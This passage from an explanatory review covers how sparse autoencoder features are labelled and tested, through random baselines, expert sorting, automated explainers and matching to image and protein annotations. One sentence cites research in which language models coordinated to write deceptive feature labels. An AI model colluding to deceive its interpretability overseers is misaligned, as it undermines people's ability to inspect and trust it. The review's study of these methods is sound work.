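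The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance of any given concept's direction lying within its reach, if reaching it means a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one of the random starting points. They conclude that the SAE must do well by combining nearly random directions. But a feature can come fairly close to a direction without reaching it. If r is the starting point and f is a perpendicular concept direction, training could move the feature to

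v = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length one and stays within the limit, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to f. The closest to f of 73,728 completely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

When the required similarity is raised to 0.95, a feature can reach a similarity of at most about 0.31 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one. This tighter limit lowered the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the decoder at uniformly random directions gave a score of 0.56. One-feature probing results hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features some will correlate with a given concept by chance. The same effect helps anyone who picks features with labelled examples, as in the refusal experiments.

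Random dictionaries and random networks also support different conclusions. If a random encoder yields a feature for sports teams, this shows only that the encoder didn't need to learn in order to find a readable feature. Gemma itself was trained and may well have learned about sports teams. The Pythia models whose weights and embeddings were both random had learned nothing from text, so they are stronger evidence that a readable feature need not reflect learning by the network.

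### Where trained and random networks separate

According to Heap and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well. Heap and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, in which the random versions of small models also did relatively badly and those of larger models caught up. That explanation fits the data, but the Anthropic result still shows that such scores can sometimes tell a trained network from a random one.

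Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied models that read chess games and found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because words and concepts in language are often both rare and closely linked, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the same way. Another likely reason is that no single token contains the concept. To represent whether a knight is on f3, a model has to track the moves, which a network with random weights hasn't learned to do. Concepts that require such a calculation would also make a harder test for language models.

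Causal tests could help in principle, since changing a feature that the network uses should change its output predictably. A random language model predicts so badly that it has no sensible behaviour to change. But the Paris test is less demanding than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes, which would be 0 for this edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which would be 1.

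On the deeper Gemma layer and on Llama, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. Similar scores in these settings are therefore weak evidence that random features are as good as learned ones. Even at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE reached 0.72, the test involves learning which combination of features to swap, so a good score doesn't show that any single feature represents a country. The earlier experiment on words starting with S was more specific, because it traced an effect on the model's answer to one component of a single feature's direction.

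Both groups want researchers to run random baselines routinely. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data as any new SAE and comparing them separately on each measure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly compares agreement between seeds with the agreement expected between random dictionaries. In its experiments with limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

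## Three language models and three experts label the same features

A high score doesn't make a label trustworthy, so an obvious next step is to have people check it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface for this and asked three interpretability researchers to sort the same 16,384 features from layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher personally chose the final category for only 85 to 106 features, and software sorted the rest. In the final results, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had good labels and 43 to 46 per cent had no coherent pattern to label.

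### Three labels and nine scores per feature

For each feature, Kim and colleagues collected 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B generated a label from these examples. Two more labels, which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had generated from different inputs, came from Neuronpedia. Differences in the inputs, as well as in the models, can therefore cause the labels to disagree.

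Every label then received three scores. Llama was the scorer for two of them, fuzzing and detection. The third uses an embedding model instead of a scorer to turn the label and the texts into vectors. This score is the chance that the label lies closer to a random text that activates the feature than to a random one that does not.

The interface also shows how far the explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Every explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so long labels don't count for more. Each group then gets a value:

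group value = ½ × (number of explainers in the group − 1) × (total weight of its phrases)

The agreement score is the sum of these values divided by three. Suppose Llama's label is "absence", Gemini's is "missing items", and GPT-4o mini's has two phrases, "things left out" and "legal text". The first three phrases form a group with a value of ½ × 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 2.5, and "legal text" has a value of zero because it appears in only one explainer's label. The agreement score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. If GPT-4o mini's label were only "legal text", the score would be 0.33.

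Kim and colleagues took the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews independently and their agreement counts as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that language models may agree because of a shared bias, and they use the scores as a second check. But Llama produced six of the nine scores for each feature, including two of the three for its own label.

### Sorting features into five categories

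In the first stage, the experts compared features with similar directions and looked for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily. One expert found that feature 13143 was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Feature 13143 seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state", much as the feature for words starting with S failed to activate on "short". Both features' labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the problem only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.

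In the second stage, the experts judged whether the labels matched the examples. In the third, they decided why the remaining labels did not match. A label could have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a context, such as a topic or tone. The examples could also have had no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation.

| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
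|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Label misses a surface pattern | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Label misses the context | 4% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainer's instructions. This conclusion depends on whether the features labelled "no coherent pattern" really lack one. The experts spent about a minute on each feature in the third stage, and none of the five categories fits a feature with a consistent pattern that the expert doesn't recognise, so the experts would most likely have labelled such a feature as noise. Kim and colleagues do suggest that features with several meanings, and features better described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own.

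### How much the software decided

The interface trained a classifier on each expert's decisions and used it to sort the remaining features. Of the features the experts sorted by hand, only 18 to 24 per cent had no coherent pattern, but that share roughly doubled once the classifier had sorted the rest. The hand-sorted features weren't a random sample, because the interface picked typical cases first and borderline ones later, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole SAE. The default settings may also have pushed the results towards an even split. Features with low average scores went straight to the third stage without inspection, and Kim and colleagues had chosen a default cut-off that roughly balanced the two groups.

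To check the results, they made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final category by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these independently. The author then read Claude's reasons and settled on a final category for each. For every category, precision (P) is the share of features placed there that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of features belonging there that were placed there. The two combine into

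F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so the 11 features whose labels missed the context count as much as all the well-explained ones together.

| Who or what sorted the features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule, using scores and similarity between features | 0.36 |
| One expert plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand-sorted features only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
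| One expert's classifier, other features only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The fixed rule did especially badly on features that the reference set counts as incoherent. It correctly identified only 10 per cent of them and passed 58 per cent as well explained, whereas individual experts identified 67 to 87 per cent. The experts were worse at recognising good labels, with a recall of 55 to 75 per cent against 84 per cent for the rule. So people tend to reject features that pass automated scoring, but they also reject some that the reference set accepts.

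Voting among the three experts contributed little to the combined result. Between them, they had sorted every feature in the reference set by hand, so their decisions replaced the classifiers' weaker ones. Those replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct decisions, summed over the three sessions. Majority votes, which could apply to only 33 features, produced a net gain of nine.

The reference set is a weak standard. It reflects one author's understanding of the categories, possibly influenced by Claude's reasons, and Kim and colleagues say it isn't independent ground truth. They add that its features are probably harder to classify than average, because the interface steered the experts towards ambiguous cases. The finding that scores alone let many incoherent features through fits the results on random networks, but the claim that nearly half of the SAE's features are noise has much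 less support.

### Reading the label before the examples

Expert 2 usually read the language models' suggestions before the activating examples. For feature 10361, the suggestion was "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the label. In the next stage, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the label was right. The same thing happened with two other features.

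Kim and colleagues describe this as anchoring, where a first piece of information has too much influence on a later judgment. The suggestion seems to have narrowed the expert's search to something too close to the literal word, rather than leading the expert to accept it. The other two experts consistently formed their own idea from the examples first and made no such reversals. Three reversals by one person are only suggestive, since nobody assigned the reading order at random, but the recommendation to show people the examples first is easy to follow.

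Reading the examples first doesn't entirely remove the influence of the suggested labels. Expert 1 found no concept in the examples for feature 582, then took "careful examination of records" from the suggestions. The expert went back to the examples and found several that didn't fit. In the first stage, the interface also showed all three experts the best-scoring label above each feature's examples as a starting point.

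Language models can receive labels in the same way. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out poor features with prompts that give a language model a reference label along with the activating examples. Under one prompt, the model must give a high consistency rating when nearly all the marked passages share one clear property, and reject features that mix unrelated meanings. This is a sensible way to get clean examples, but it removes features that don't fit one clear idea before anyone studies them.

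### The text behind a label

A label depends on the text that researchers run through the network, so familiar concepts can enter the label before an explainer starts writing. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with single neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For each neuron, the researchers read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four collections of text.

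Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

The 25 neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections of sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, in 82 per cent of those for random directions, and in only 14 per cent of sets drawn at random. A direction's top sentences can therefore look meaningful even if the direction isn't a neuron or anything else that training singled out. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this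 partly by the fact that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together within a region tend to be alike.

The same thing could happen to an SAE feature. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures how much a sentence asks about a song, and the second how much it describes a dated event. A feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and is active when its value is above 2.

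| Sample | Activation | Feature value | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | (5, 0) | 3.0 | Yes |
| Questions | (4, 0) | 2.4 | Yes |
| Questions | (1, 0) | 0.6 | No |
| Encyclopedia | (0, 4) | 3.2 | Yes |
| Encyclopedia | (0, 3) | 2.4 | Yes |
| Encyclopedia | (0, 1) | 0.8 | No |

An explainer could reasonably label the feature "questions about songs" if its activating examples came from the questions, or "dated historical events" if they came from the encyclopedia. Each label would do well in a test on its own kind of text. Suppose a scorer tests the song label on a mixture where half the activating texts come from each source and the non-activating texts mention neither subject. It would accept half of the activating texts and reject all the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. That is about the median score in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, so a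 label with a typical score could still miss half of the texts that activate its feature.

A more varied corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron labels are safer because their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, although it accepts that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text. SAE features are meant to be more specific than neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns doesn't apply to them. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some more general directions. Within one collection, for about a quarter of the pairs of neurons and common words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range. This held in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but that is far more often than chance would produce.

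Selecting the strongest activations narrows the evidence further, as the labels for the buffer feature showed. Among the Quora questions, the 1 per cent least like the rest filled 48 per cent of all the top-ten places. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. An explainer would keep seeing the same few odd sentences and could give many neurons similar labels. The changing patterns still persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers. Sampling from all levels of activation, as Kim and colleagues did, gives the explainer broader evidence but can make labels vaguer.

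### Fitting a feature into a short phrase

Automated labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2. The explainer model is given text with a neuron's activations and writes a short account of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). According to OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, most of the labels for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting.

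OpenAI lists describing each neuron in a short phrase as a limitation of the method. A neuron may respond to many separate things, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. An explainer limited to a few words will then either pick the closest familiar concept or give no explanation.

Some prompts now let the explainer decline to label a feature. One in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) asks for a phrase of two to six words but also accepts "Uninterpretable", with the warning that a forced label is worse than none. This prevents some false labels. But the explainer can give that answer for either an unfamiliar pattern or a random collection of texts, and the output doesn't show which it was.

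The same prompt gives the explainer expectations by associating early layers with words, formatting and names, middle layers with things like reasoning and style, and late layers with the form of the answer, including refusal and compliance. The general guidance about early and late layers is a broad assumption, but a researcher interested in French verbs would have no reason to mention refusal. By the test used here, mentioning it is hidden supervision, though probably a weak form, since refusal is only one item on a long list and the explainer doesn't have to use it.

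Explainers also tend to write overly broad labels, though no prompt asks for them. Leo Gao, one of OpenAI's researchers on the 2023 project, noticed this early on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts resembling an SAE feature's activating examples. In early trials, adding an automated label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading some of them, Tian and colleagues suspected that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

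People may also favor meaning over form. Expert 3 in the study by Kim and colleagues found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. If an explainer labels a group of words by subject when they actually share a string of letters, a reader with the same tendency may accept the label.

### Scorers and readers with the same habits

A scorer should catch such mistakes, but it may interpret the texts in the same way as the explainer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Llama could be biased towards its own labels, but argue that yes-or-no questions about texts leave less room for this than asking it to rate a label's quality. That is plausible, but such questions don't help when the explainer and scorer make the same association, as they did with the random network's "hand" feature. Using a different model as the scorer would probably help somewhat, though models trained on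 similar text may share many associations. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels for features, so the scorer's independence matters for security as well as accuracy.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good score, even from an unbiased scorer, is only evidence of association and doesn't establish that the network uses the named concept. They also warn that people tend to look for human patterns and may project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structures.

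As an earlier case, they cite research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested whether such groups make sense to people. In its word intrusion test, a person sees several words from one group and one that doesn't belong, in random order, and has to find the intruder. The group's score is the share of people who choose correctly. In an example from *Topic Models*, a set of slides by Boyd-Graber, one of the researchers, the intruder is easier to find among "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" than among "americans", "japanese", "jewish", "states" and "terrorist".

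Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting new documents could have less meaningful topics. A group of words can improve a model's predictions even when people see no connection between them. The intrusion test guards against one kind of wishful reading, because people have to detect the pattern before anyone names it. But it still favours familiar patterns, since a person who doesn't see what the words share can't find the intruder.

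Individual annotators also differ in how many patterns they find. The six in the BERT study averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. Part of the difference may arise because they looked at different directions, but Bolukbasi and colleagues think annotators imagined some of the patterns.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

A stricter approach is to look for texts that contradict a label. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, ran them through the network and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the results, which raised the scores. Expert 3 asked for a box for entering text to see whether a feature responds. Typing "state" into such a box would have exposed the gap in feature 13143 immediately.

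Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned the idea into a formal test of those GPT-4 labels. They treated each label as claiming both that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others, and that it has a causal role in carrying the concept through the network's computation. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind claimed.

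Kim and colleagues describe more recent systems in which agents propose a label, test it on new inputs and revise it over several rounds, but they point out that a language model still makes the final judgment. All these methods need an existing phrase because they need a claim to try to refute. They can replace a poor phrase with a better one, and repeated failure could indicate that no available phrase fits, but they don't supply a new concept.

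### Testing a feature without a label

Tian and colleagues' method doesn't need a phrase describing the feature. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activate the feature and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For a feature that seems to be about watermelons, the new texts might mention a watermelon-eating contest or a recipe for sorbet. If seven of the ten activated the feature, its sensitivity would be 0.7.

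They tested an SAE with about a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity, including most of those with high label scores. But of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2 per cent) had 0.2 or less. These shares are small, but the features looked good by the usual measure.

The low values could mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent of the 24 texts that had activated it. The sample was small, but it suggests that the low values arose mostly because features failed to activate on suitable texts.

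Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

The test uses no label, but it depends on which texts a language model generates as similar, and the human check depends on which texts people consider similar. Given "station", "static" and "Stanford", a model could easily generate "state", which feature 13143 would miss. The low result would then reveal a real gap in what the feature detects. But a feature that followed a consistent rule would also look insensitive if the new texts broke that rule and the annotators didn't notice. The test also leaves out rare features, because Tian and colleagues required 15 examples of each feature from two million tokens. They also excluded features that stopped responding when they shortened the text around the example. Together these filters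 removed 79 per cent of the features in the SAEs with a million features.

### What a feature does to the output

A description of the texts that activate a feature may not explain what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could help the network start the next word with a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The activating examples would look the same in both cases.

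Some methods therefore add information about the output. The network has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the match between this vector and a feature's direction estimates how much the feature promotes the token:

score of token t = (normalised feature direction) · (output vector of t)

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes earlier research that gave a language model such tokens as extra evidence for writing a label. With this evidence, the model can correct a label that describes only the input, but the new label is still an existing phrase in the model's own words.

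Liu and Deng use the weights instead of an explainer. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the tokens it promotes most include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they are forms of "your" in several languages. Applying the same calculation to the encoder and the network's input vectors gives the tokens that tend to activate a feature. Neither calculation needs a corpus, so the choice of examples can't affect the result, although the text used to train the SAE still can.

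Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of the two Gemma 2 models were semantic. The exact share means little, because they chose the thresholds after inspecting several layers and set each one at the median of a single layer. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features matched tokens on the input side but almost none did on the output side. In its last layer, over half promoted a coherent group of output tokens.

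To test whether the calculated tokens matter in practice, the researchers removed semantic features one at a time on text that activated them strongly. They compared the resulting change in the associated token's score with the change from removing another feature of matched size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. These results are better evidence of what a feature does than a label that only predicts when the feature is active, but they cover only features that had already passed the test for coherent tokens.

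This approach relies on existing tokens, though it doesn't require an existing phrase. Liu and Deng included the spelling test because it matches what people expect, so a feature that promotes ten unrelated-looking tokens fails even if the network uses it consistently. They don't treat such features as useless. A feature may change which earlier words the next layer attends to without promoting any recognisable token, and they measure that effect separately. For features with coherent tokens, somebody still has to work out what the tokens have in common. This is easy for "freezer" and "ice" because we already have the concept of cold.

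## Naming features from fixed lists: images and proteins

When experts have already annotated a collection of photographs or proteins, researchers can compare each feature with the annotations and name it after the one it fits best, instead of writing a free-text label. Anyone with the same data can repeat the comparison, and the result doesn't depend on a language model's choice of words. The drawback is that a feature can only get a name that someone listed in advance.

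### Matching features to bird attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two image collections. CUB contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as upperpart colour or breast pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using one activation per image and dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

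To match features to attributes, they recorded only whether a feature is active on an image, not how strongly. They then scored each match with F1, the same combination of precision and recall that Kim and colleagues used for their experts. In the simplest version, each attribute gets the single feature with the highest F1.

This works badly when an SAE has split an attribute among several features, so Klotz and colleagues also let a group of up to three features stand for one attribute. Their procedure picks one feature, sets aside the labelled images it already covers, and looks for the feature that best fits the rest. The group counts as active if any of its members is active. Suppose 20 photographs in a collection have the label "striped belly":

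| Features used | Striped bellies found | Other images wrongly included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 20 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Two | 18 of 20 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adding the second feature identifies six more striped bellies but introduces one more mistake. The procedure stops if adding another feature doesn't raise F1.

Groups of features consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. But they still scored well below probes trained with the labels on the same activations, so the SAEs recovered only part of the activations' information about these attributes.

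Larger dictionaries benefit more from chance matches, as they did in the probing tests. An untrained SAE's match scores rose steadily with dictionary size, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted them from the trained SAEs' scores. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher. An existing measure, based on how similar the images that activate a feature are, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

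### Changing one attribute in the picture

A feature can match an attribute because it responds to something that usually appears with the attribute. For example, the feature matched to "sports ball" in COCO was most active on four tennis pictures, at least one of which showed no ball.

To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time. The model might turn a bird's plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. For COCO it only removed objects, because adding them often made the scene implausible. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They checked every pair of scenes by eye, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a later blind check of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected about one in ten.

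For each pair, a matched group of features scores 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it does neither. The total is

score = (average for the attribute added) − (average for the attribute removed)

Suppose the "spotted" features switch on in 60 per cent of pairs, the "plain" features switch off in 30 per cent, and neither group ever changes the wrong way. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9, out of a maximum of 2. For COCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

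Groups matched to attributes that the edits were not meant to change also switched on or off, in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. They are low enough for the main comparison, but either the features or the edits could be at fault.

### When a larger dictionary agrees less

For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the matches between features and labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features. The editing score peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Features in the larger dictionaries fitted the labels on existing photographs better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On COCO, three of the four SAE designs also scored lower on the editing test at the largest sizes, although their matches had improved or levelled off.

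Matryoshka SAEs were an exception on COCO, where they kept improving up to 2,048 features, and most of the declines were milder with DINOv2. Overfitting may explain part of the result for birds, since two designs got worse at reconstructing unseen photographs as their dictionaries grew, but it can't explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for finding features for these attributes. However, they define interpretability as agreement with human-annotated concepts, so a feature for anything else does not improve the score. They acknowledge this limit and suspect that some unmatched features capture low-level or background patterns the network uses. A larger dictionary could contain more of these features and still score worse on the benchmark.

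The list may also have influenced the training. Three of the four designs used a sparsity level of 32, which the researchers note is the average number of attributes annotated in a bird photograph. That is also a common setting, and a later comparison favoured levels of 16 to 32, but that comparison used the same annotations. Researchers with a list of 10 attributes per photograph might have chosen a different level.

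### Names written from the images

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and named its features without starting from a list of concepts. They gave GPT-4o the images that activated each feature most strongly, with masks showing where the feature was active, and it wrote a short description. Because the wording was unrestricted, the names carry the same risks as other free-text labels. The descriptions are only for human readers, and nothing else in the method depends on them.

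The later steps do depend on a list, namely the dataset's class names. The aim of *ConceptScope* is to find biases in labelled image collections. About three-quarters of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles, for example, are on a beach. To decide whether a feature belongs to the class or just accompanies it, Choi and Lim measure how well CLIP matches the class name to the whole picture, to the picture with the feature's region hidden, and to that region alone:

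alignment = ½ × (whole picture ÷ region hidden + region alone ÷ whole picture)

Suppose the whole picture scores 0.30 for "sea turtle". With the shell hidden it scores 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27. The shell's alignment is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, which is 1.2. With the sand hidden the picture scores 0.29, and the sand alone scores 0.15, so the sand's alignment is about 0.77. After averaging over the class, the method treats features with unusually high alignment as part of what makes something a sea turtle. It treats the others as context, and counts context features that are unusually strong in the class as biases.

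The features didn't come from a list of suspected biases, so the method could find biases that nobody had annotated, such as objects that often appear together in ImageNet. The class names still determine what counts as a bias, since sand would not be a bias in a class called "beach". Choi and Lim validated the features against annotations in six datasets, which cover objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. The features predicted these labels better than captions from two vision-language models did. This is good evidence for the concepts in the six datasets, but it can't confirm the names of features for other concepts.

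### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and biologists have long recorded which stretches of a chain fold into a known structure or bind a particular molecule. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, collects many of these records. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used Swiss-Prot to name features of a small, eight-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. For each of the model's six layers, they trained SAEs with 10,240 features on five million protein sequences from a collection that was also part of ESM-2's training data.

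They compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Many annotations cover a whole domain, a distinct unit of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to just a few positions in it. One feature was active on two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. It made no mistakes on the 45 examples in the test set, but it covered only 1.1 per cent of the annotated amino acids, so its ordinary F1 score would have been about 0.02.

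Simon and Zou therefore counted amino acids for precision but domains for recall:

precision = active amino acids inside annotated domains ÷ all active amino acids

recall = annotated domains containing an active amino acid ÷ all annotated domains

Under this rule, the recombinase feature has a recall of 1. A feature counts as matched if its F1 for some concept is above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set.

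Suppose Swiss-Prot lists ten domains of one kind, each 100 amino acids long. A feature is active on 20 amino acids. Sixteen of them lie in eight of the listed domains, two in each, and the other four lie in two proteins not annotated with this domain.

| Method of counting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids for both | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/1,000 = 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Domains for recall | 16/20 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
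| The same, if the list had missed a domain in each of the two proteins | 20/20 = 1.00 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0.91 |

In the best layer, 2,548 features had a match, about a quarter of the dictionary, which leaves 7,692 without one. Across all layers, the share with a match was below 20 per cent. (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, give the number of matched features as 2,309, possibly from a later version of the study.)

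For comparison, at most 46 of the 320 neurons in a layer (14 per cent) had a match, so SAE features and neurons differ much less in the share matched than in the number matched. The range of concepts is stronger evidence for the SAEs, because their features matched up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15.

The 2,548 features share 143 concept names, an average of about 18 features per name. The recall rule makes this sharing likely, because any feature that reliably picks out a small piece of a domain gets the whole domain's name. A name can also be too narrow. Three features matched the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped structures in one family of proteins. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.61, responded to beta barrels more generally but got the name of the closest concept on the list.

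Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 whose weights they had shuffled, and none of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This separates the trained and shuffled networks much more clearly than fuzzing scores separated trained and random language models, and it suggests that the matches depend on something ESM-2 learned. The choice of list matters here too. Hundreds of features from the shuffled network each responded to a single type of amino acid, much as features from random language models responded to single words, and they would have counted as matches if the 433 concepts had included the names of amino acids.

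### A wrong feature or an incomplete list

The four stray amino acids in the example count as false positives until someone looks at the two proteins. Someone has to do that to tell whether to correct the feature's score or the list.

In the bird photographs, a mismatch between feature and label could come from a missing label or an imprecise feature. Among the four pictures that most strongly activated the features matched to "striped breast", one clearly showed stripes that the annotators had missed. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds lacked the label, but the annotators were right. The orange was on the underside, so the features had picked up the colour but not its position.

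Simon and Zou found missing annotations in Swiss-Prot by looking for proteins that strongly activated a feature but lacked the expected annotation. One feature was active on a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation, and the exception had a closely similar sequence around the active position. Its entry in InterPro, a separate database, mentions a Nudix motif. In the same way, they found a protein missing its annotation for a peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also lists.

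A match in InterPro confirms only that each protein contains the motif or domain, not that the feature was active there. The match also means that the knowledge already existed and was missing only from Swiss-Prot. The preprint's reviewers on PREreview, a site for open peer review, asked why nobody had searched for similar proteins with BLAST, the standard tool for comparing sequences, and copied their annotations. They thought a feature would be especially useful where such tools find no annotation to copy.

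A third feature comes closer to that. It responds to positions around the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot marks these sites in one of the proteins, and Simon and Zou used the feature to propose sites in others that lack this annotation, though they note that the proposals still need validation. They also write that false positives often indicate missing annotations, but two confirmed cases and one proposal are weak evidence that this happens often.

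### Selecting the autoencoder with the list

Simon and Zou used the annotations to choose an SAE as well as to name its features. They trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings. For each SAE, they found the best-matching feature for each of 135 Swiss-Prot concepts and averaged the scores, then kept the SAE with the highest average. They openly describe this method, which they chose because it reflects biological interpretability more directly than sparsity does.

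This is hidden supervision, because someone with a different list of concepts could have kept a different SAE. An SAE with several features for an undiscovered binding pattern but slightly worse features for known domains would not have been selected. The final counts use a fuller set of concepts and include held-out proteins, which protects against chance matches but not against a preference for biology that Swiss-Prot already covers.

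Researchers can also use fixed lists of concepts to compare networks. Yang, Yang and Parsan report in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction* that SAEs trained on a three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 capture significantly more biological concepts than SAEs trained on smaller models. This comparison is useful, but it leaves out anything a network has learned about biology that researchers don't yet know.

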